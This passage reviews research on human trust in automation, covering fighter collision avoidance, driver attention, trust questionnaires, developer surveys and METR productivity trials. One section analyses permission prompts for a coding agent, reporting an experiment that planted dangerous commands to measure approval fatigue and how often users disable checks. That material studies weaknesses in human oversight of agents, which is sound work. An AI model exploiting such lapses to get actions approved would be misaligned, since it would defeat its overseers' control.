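The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out in a hard turn. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that reacted early would keep interfering with normal flying. Suppose pilots make 10,000 steep dives and one pilot passes out. A system that took over several seconds early might interrupt 500 dives to prevent that one crash, while one that waited until almost every conscious pilot had pulled up might interrupt only two. Waiting leaves less room for error in the map or the calculation, but it avoids most of the conflict over control that troubled the operators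 of Chiou's robot.

Test pilots' trust depended on having no nuisance interventions, a recovery manoeuvre that resembled what they would have done themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) also credit close agreement between the cultures of the engineers and the test pilots, and conclude that the way the team designed and tested the system helped to calibrate trust. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, this research ran from 2012 to 2014 and continued among pilots in the field after the system entered the fleet in September 2014.

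Auto-GCAS is a plausible example of good fit, and researchers studied trust in it directly. But nobody compared it with an otherwise identical system that intervened earlier, so the research can't show how much of the trust came from the timing of its interventions. Test pilots who helped refine the system may also have trusted it more because they had seen engineers fix its faults.

The technology dates from the mid-1980s, but its adoption was long delayed. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, presents the delay as a case of deadly distrust. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, the early system worked, but data storage wasn't good enough for operational aircraft, and the prospect of saving money finally persuaded the Pentagon. Distrust may have contributed, but the delay alone is poor evidence of it.

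The slides' other case is a Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in the Gulf of Mexico in 2015, killing 11 people. Its crew became disoriented in fog at night and set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. ASASI attributes this to a reluctance to use automation. The crew may instead have been too disoriented to realise how urgently they needed the hover.

### Robots driven by hand at Fukushima

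In a similar case, workers steered robots by remote control after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to distrust, but they cite another publication for the claim and present no data on the operators' attitudes. They describe plant workers who had only brief training and then drove the robots for many hours in protective suits, sometimes with radiation alarms going off. Such conditions would have made help from the robot valuable, but they would also have made it hard to learn a new function or take a chance on one.

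The same paper gives two other reasons why disaster teams still drive robots by hand. Collapsed buildings are unpredictable, and some decisions, such as whether a victim is alive, need human judgement. Either reason could justify manual control even without distrust. The paper also describes distrust as a trait of cautious industries, so managers rather than operators may have made the choice. To identify disuse at Fukushima, researchers would need to know who rejected the autonomous functions and why.

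### Drivers' attention

Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, takes most of its evidence about drivers' attention to partial automation from experts' opinions and drivers' own accounts. The experts warn of "automation complacency", in which a driver comes to assume the car can handle anything. Guy Mangiamele, who runs a car-testing firm, said a system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it got something wrong. At an average of 40 mph, that is 12 to 25 hours of driving, far longer than the half hour or so that people can monitor a system effectively.

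The article also suggests that better systems can be more dangerous, but that would require drivers' attention to fall faster than the system improves. Suppose a system makes ten serious errors in 100,000 miles and drivers miss 10% of them, which leaves one dangerous outcome. If a better system makes one error over the same distance and drivers miss half of such errors, the expected number of dangerous outcomes falls to 0.5, so the car is twice as safe even though drivers are much less attentive.

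Kyle Shanahan's crash looks more complicated in this account than in the earlier one. Shanahan, who had used Tesla's system for years, told reporters in August that he had wrongly assumed it was on when he bent down for his phone. He said he had "zero worries" at 20 mph on Autopilot. If the system was off, he was both inattentive and mistaken about what the car was doing, and a clearer display might have helped him more than a warning not to trust the automation.

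A field study could separate these problems by recording where the same drivers look on similar roads with the system on and off, and by following them for months as they get used to it. It would also have to record which mode the drivers thought the car was in.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for approval before each action by default, although users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic, which also sells the product, has published data on how people use these controls, but outsiders can't inspect the records.

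Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

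Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but 91% of turns ran without one. New users can also stop a bad action by refusing permission, so counting only interruptions understates how much they intervene.

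Experience may not have changed people's behaviour, because the experienced users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The data cover users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent and gave up after 30 sessions don't appear among the experienced users.

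Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Well-calibrated users would likewise intervene less as an agent improved. In data from Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which are probably harder to supervise.

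The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which promotes a feature that replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. It reports that users approved 97% of prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The high approval rate doesn't show that users had stopped reading the prompts, because if 99% of the actions were safe, a perfect supervisor would have approved 99% of them.

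Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, though some rejections may have been requests for changes rather than objections to a mistake. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

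| | Approved by the tester | Blocked by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the automatic check | 800 | 137 |
| Allowed by the automatic check | 110 | 6 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, though people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files might do better.

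The experiment supports the claim that frequent prompts make people worse at supervising an agent, but it doesn't show that prompts make people distrust the agent. A tester who approves a dangerous command without reading it may be bored or may trust the agent too much.

### Choice of system and correct reliance

Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions than others. These users may already have been more productive, or had work that suited an agent. In sessions that a safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%), but people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Drivers who choose automation may also differ from those who don't. Carscoops describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night and relies on the car to help.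 If many such drivers choose partial automation, their crash rate could be high even if the system makes each of them safer.

A change in the default setting gives researchers a better comparison, because many users keep the default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans but left it optional for large companies. Researchers could compare how errors and output changed in the two groups. They would have to assume that the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, a weaker assumption than that people who choose different modes are alike.

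Researchers would still need to know when relying on the machine was correct. Anthropic knew this in its experiment because it had planted the dangerous command. In studies of ordinary use, researchers can sometimes find this out from other records. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* compares allergy alerts that clinicians overrode with drugs the patient had already taken safely. If the patient had tolerated the drug before, overriding the alert was probably right.

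Ray and colleagues propose identifying alert fatigue by first measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, then looking for a sustained fall that other causes can't explain. This measure would distinguish fatigue from a high but sensible override rate. It would not show whether clinicians had come to distrust the alerts or had become too busy to read them, so researchers would also have to ask the clinicians.

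## Surveys and trust questionnaires

To measure trust in a machine, researchers have to ask people about it, because usage records can show whether someone followed or ignored the machine but not what they thought of it. People's answers depend on how the question is worded and may not match what they do.

### A scale built from words

In the 1990s, a group at the State University of New York at Buffalo argued in *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems* that existing questionnaires had no basis in data and did not separate trust from distrust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) described the group's new questionnaire in a US Air Force report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, which became a journal article in 2000. To develop it, they asked people how closely various words were related to trust or distrust,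 grouped words with similar ratings, and turned the groups into 12 statements.

People rate each of the 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". To get a single score, researchers usually subtract each distrust rating from 8 and then average all 12 numbers.

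This questionnaire became the most popular in the field, but Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that it skews towards positive ratings. The scoring could be one reason. Someone with no reason to distrust a pump controller, and little reason to trust it, may give 1 to all five distrust statements and 4 to the other seven. Once the distrust answers are reversed, their score is (5 × 7 + 7 × 4)/12 = 5.25, well above the midpoint of 4, although they have no real opinion.

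A constant bias does little harm if a researcher compares two machines on the same scale. It matters more if the researcher treats any score above 4 as evidence of trust, or if scores are already so high that they can hardly rise.

Expert reviewers for a database of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University criticize Jian and colleagues for testing single words but publishing full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. It is unclear whether the researchers ever tested the statements.

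Researchers designed later scales to fix some of these faults. *Initial validation of the trust of automated systems test (TOAST)* (2020) proposes nine statements in two groups, one on how well people understand a system and one on how well they think it performs. Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has separate ratings for a robot's competence and its moral qualities, such as sincerity. People can also answer "does not fit" when a quality doesn't apply.

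### Whether distrust is just low trust

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. The management researchers Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies had argued in *Trust and Distrust* (1998) that the two are separate attitudes, and that a person can hold both towards the same partner. For example, a programmer might be confident that an AI agent will write working code and also worry that it will delete something.

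The single score poorly represents people who are both very confident and very wary. Someone who gives 7 to all 12 statements for this reason scores 4.5, while someone who gives 4 to everything scores 4. Yet the first person may use the agent all day and check everything it does, while the second may hardly think about it.

Randall Spain, Ernesto Bustamante and James Bliss tested the scale's structure in 2008 and found that its trust and distrust statements formed two separate factors. This supports the idea of two attitudes, but negatively worded statements often group together simply because some people agree with whatever they read or don't notice the reversed wording. The programmer could also have a single attitude with high specificity, trusting the agent to write code but not to handle files. The evidence for two attitudes would be stronger if distrust ratings predicted something that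 trust ratings didn't, such as how often people check, when both sets of ratings concern the same task.

Neither kind of score shows whether trust is too low, since a score of 3 might be too low for one machine and too high for another. There is also no rule for converting a trust score into a level of capability, so being right 80% of the time does not correspond to a score of 5.6 out of 7.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

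Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust. They found that most studies don't explicitly distinguish trust from reliance, and that the measures of calibration often limited what the results could show. To be included, a study only had to match trust to capability in some way, for example by expecting people to trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. People could meet that expectation and still overtrust both systems. None of the studies took place in the field, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts.

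In *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Colleen Patton and Christopher Wickens reviewed studies that had measured both trust in a machine and reliance on it. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who reported more trust in a machine did not necessarily rely on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the machine was, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance did as the machine became more reliable.

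Some of this weakness may come from the measurements. If a questionnaire or a count of behaviour gives different results each time for the same person, the observed correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the questionnaire × consistency of the behaviour measure)

If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, the questionnaire has a consistency of 0.9, and a short experiment with few decisions measures reliance with a consistency of only 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.3. Trust would then appear to explain 9% of the variation in reliance instead of 25%. Even with perfect measurement, trust would not fully predict reliance, which also depends on other factors.

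A designer who wants to know whether people will use a warning correctly should watch them use it. A questionnaire is more useful for finding out why people ignored the warning.

### The dispute over folk models

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more sweeping objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They call an everyday notion a folk model if it seems to explain something but only renames it. Their main example is complacency. An investigator says that an officer failed to check the ship's position because he was complacent. Asked what complacency is, the investigator offers overconfidence or self-satisfaction, which are further labels, rather than anything measurable, such as how often the officer looked at each instrument.

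Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that folk models are hard to falsify, because an investigator can find complacency after any failure and no observation would count against that finding. They added that people overgeneralize these models, for example by using a result about students watching a simulated gauge to explain an airline crash. They wanted researchers to use concepts closer to observable performance.

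Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They cited many experiments that measure these three concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and argued that each is distinct from performance. Two pilots may fly equally well while one is close to their limit. A researcher can detect the difference by giving both a second task, and can then predict which pilot will struggle in an emergency. The remedies also differ. An overloaded operator needs less to do, while one who has lost track of the situation may need a better display.

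Dekker and Hollnagel are right about how people often use words like "complacency" after accidents, and that a label can end an inquiry too early. But a folk notion can become measurable. In an experiment published in 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. They defined complacency as the gap between the readings a person needed to check before accepting a diagnosis and those they did check. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. The result could have come out the other way, so this version of complacency is falsifiable.

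The reply is more convincing for workload than for trust. If trust ratings correlate only weakly with reliance across people, they are a poor guide to who will miss a failure. The stronger evidence for trust as a concept comes from following the same people over time. In Lee and Moray's study, operators' trust ratings helped to explain when they switched to manual control.

### Surveys of use and trust

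Large surveys usually replace the 12 statements with one question. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it, so low stated trust doesn't guarantee careful use.

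Software developers are a useful group to follow because they took up AI early. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the share who said they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" fell from 43% to 33%, and the share who distrusted it rose from 30% to 46%, according to Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025).

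Much of this change may come from a difference in who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the roughly 37,600 who said they used AI, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only users. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered the one about trust, including the 21.5% who didn't use AI. The last column of the table gives the 2025 figures for users, assuming that every non-user distrusted AI.

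| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, users only, if all non-users distrusted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43% | 33% | 42% |
| Neither | 27% | 22% | 28% |
| Distrust | 30% | 46% | 31% |

On that assumption, users' opinions hardly changed. The assumption is extreme, since some non-users probably trusted AI or had no opinion. Trust among users therefore probably did fall, but by less than ten points. The share of people with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% to 60%, and a similar change in who answered could explain nearly all of that fall. Stack Overflow publishes individual answers, so researchers can check this by comparing AI users in one survey with AI users in the other.

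Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered a new question about trust in output from "AI tools or AI agents". The answers described circumstances instead of degrees of trust.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
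| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow added up every answer except distrust and "not sure", and reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because the question had changed. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI's accuracy in 2025 could truthfully say in 2026 that they trusted it for low-risk tasks, without having changed their mind. The new question is still an improvement, because most developers seem to trust AI only under certain conditions, which a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" can't express.

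All these figures come from volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. The surveys also had no questions about how well any tool suited the work, so they can't show whether poor fit causes distrust.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

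The 2024 and 2025 questions asked about accuracy, and a tool can be worth using even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, and asking an AI and checking its answer takes *c* minutes. If the answer is right with probability *p*, and the developer does the task by hand whenever it is wrong, the expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*. That is less than *h* when

*p* > *c*/*h*

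If asking AI to do a one-hour task and checking its answer takes 24 minutes, using AI saves time only if it is right more than 40% of the time. If better tools cut the 24 minutes to 10, the threshold falls to 17%. A developer whose estimate of the chance that AI is right drops from 35% to 30% over the same period will start using AI even though they trust it less.

This fits the 48% who trust output they can easily verify. But it assumes that checking catches errors, and a missed error can do far more harm than the loss of an hour. In the 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", the kind of error that is easiest to miss.

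New users can also lower average trust without anyone changing their mind. If 30 of the first 50 users trust AI, but only six of the next 30 do, the share of users who trust it falls from 60% to 45%. Some newcomers may use AI because their employer expects it. Experienced users may also try harder tasks and see more failures.

Still, individuals who use AI more often may trust it more. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. An earlier survey, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), found that 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Familiarity may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more often.

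### A trial that contradicted its participants

Surveys also ask people how much AI helps them, and researchers can check those answers by timing the work. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this check in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Their 16 developers submitted 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models at the time.

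Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers' mistake is much clearer, because even a 2% slowdown would have left them 22 percentage points too optimistic. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and more writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. That work may have felt easier, and people may assume that easier work takes less time.

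The developers' belief that AI saved them time is close to trust as Lee and See define it, although the trial did not measure trust with a questionnaire. They still believed this after weeks of experience, even though AI had slowed them down, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. Like the users whose confidence rose with a new display while their accuracy didn't, they had little feedback to correct them. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show whether a better-fitted tool would have avoided the slowdown.

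### Newer tools

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents, and collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for returning developers (interval: 38% cut to 9% increase). For new participants, the estimated cut was 4% (interval: 15% cut to 9% increase), and both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

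METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer holds back two of the four, the measured saving is 12.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

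METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now than they did in early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The lesson about self-reports has held up better. However, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up, estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, which suggests they had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

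Self-reported gains from AI have become very large. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an interactive dashboard for a project that has little need for one.

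METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

Newer models seem to help people more than older ones. In METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone worked on the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either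 model helped, or whether people would have judged that help correctly.

Researchers can also check self-reports against work records. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, reviewing code took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. A developer may therefore be right to report writing code much faster, even if a colleague spends part of the time saved checking it.
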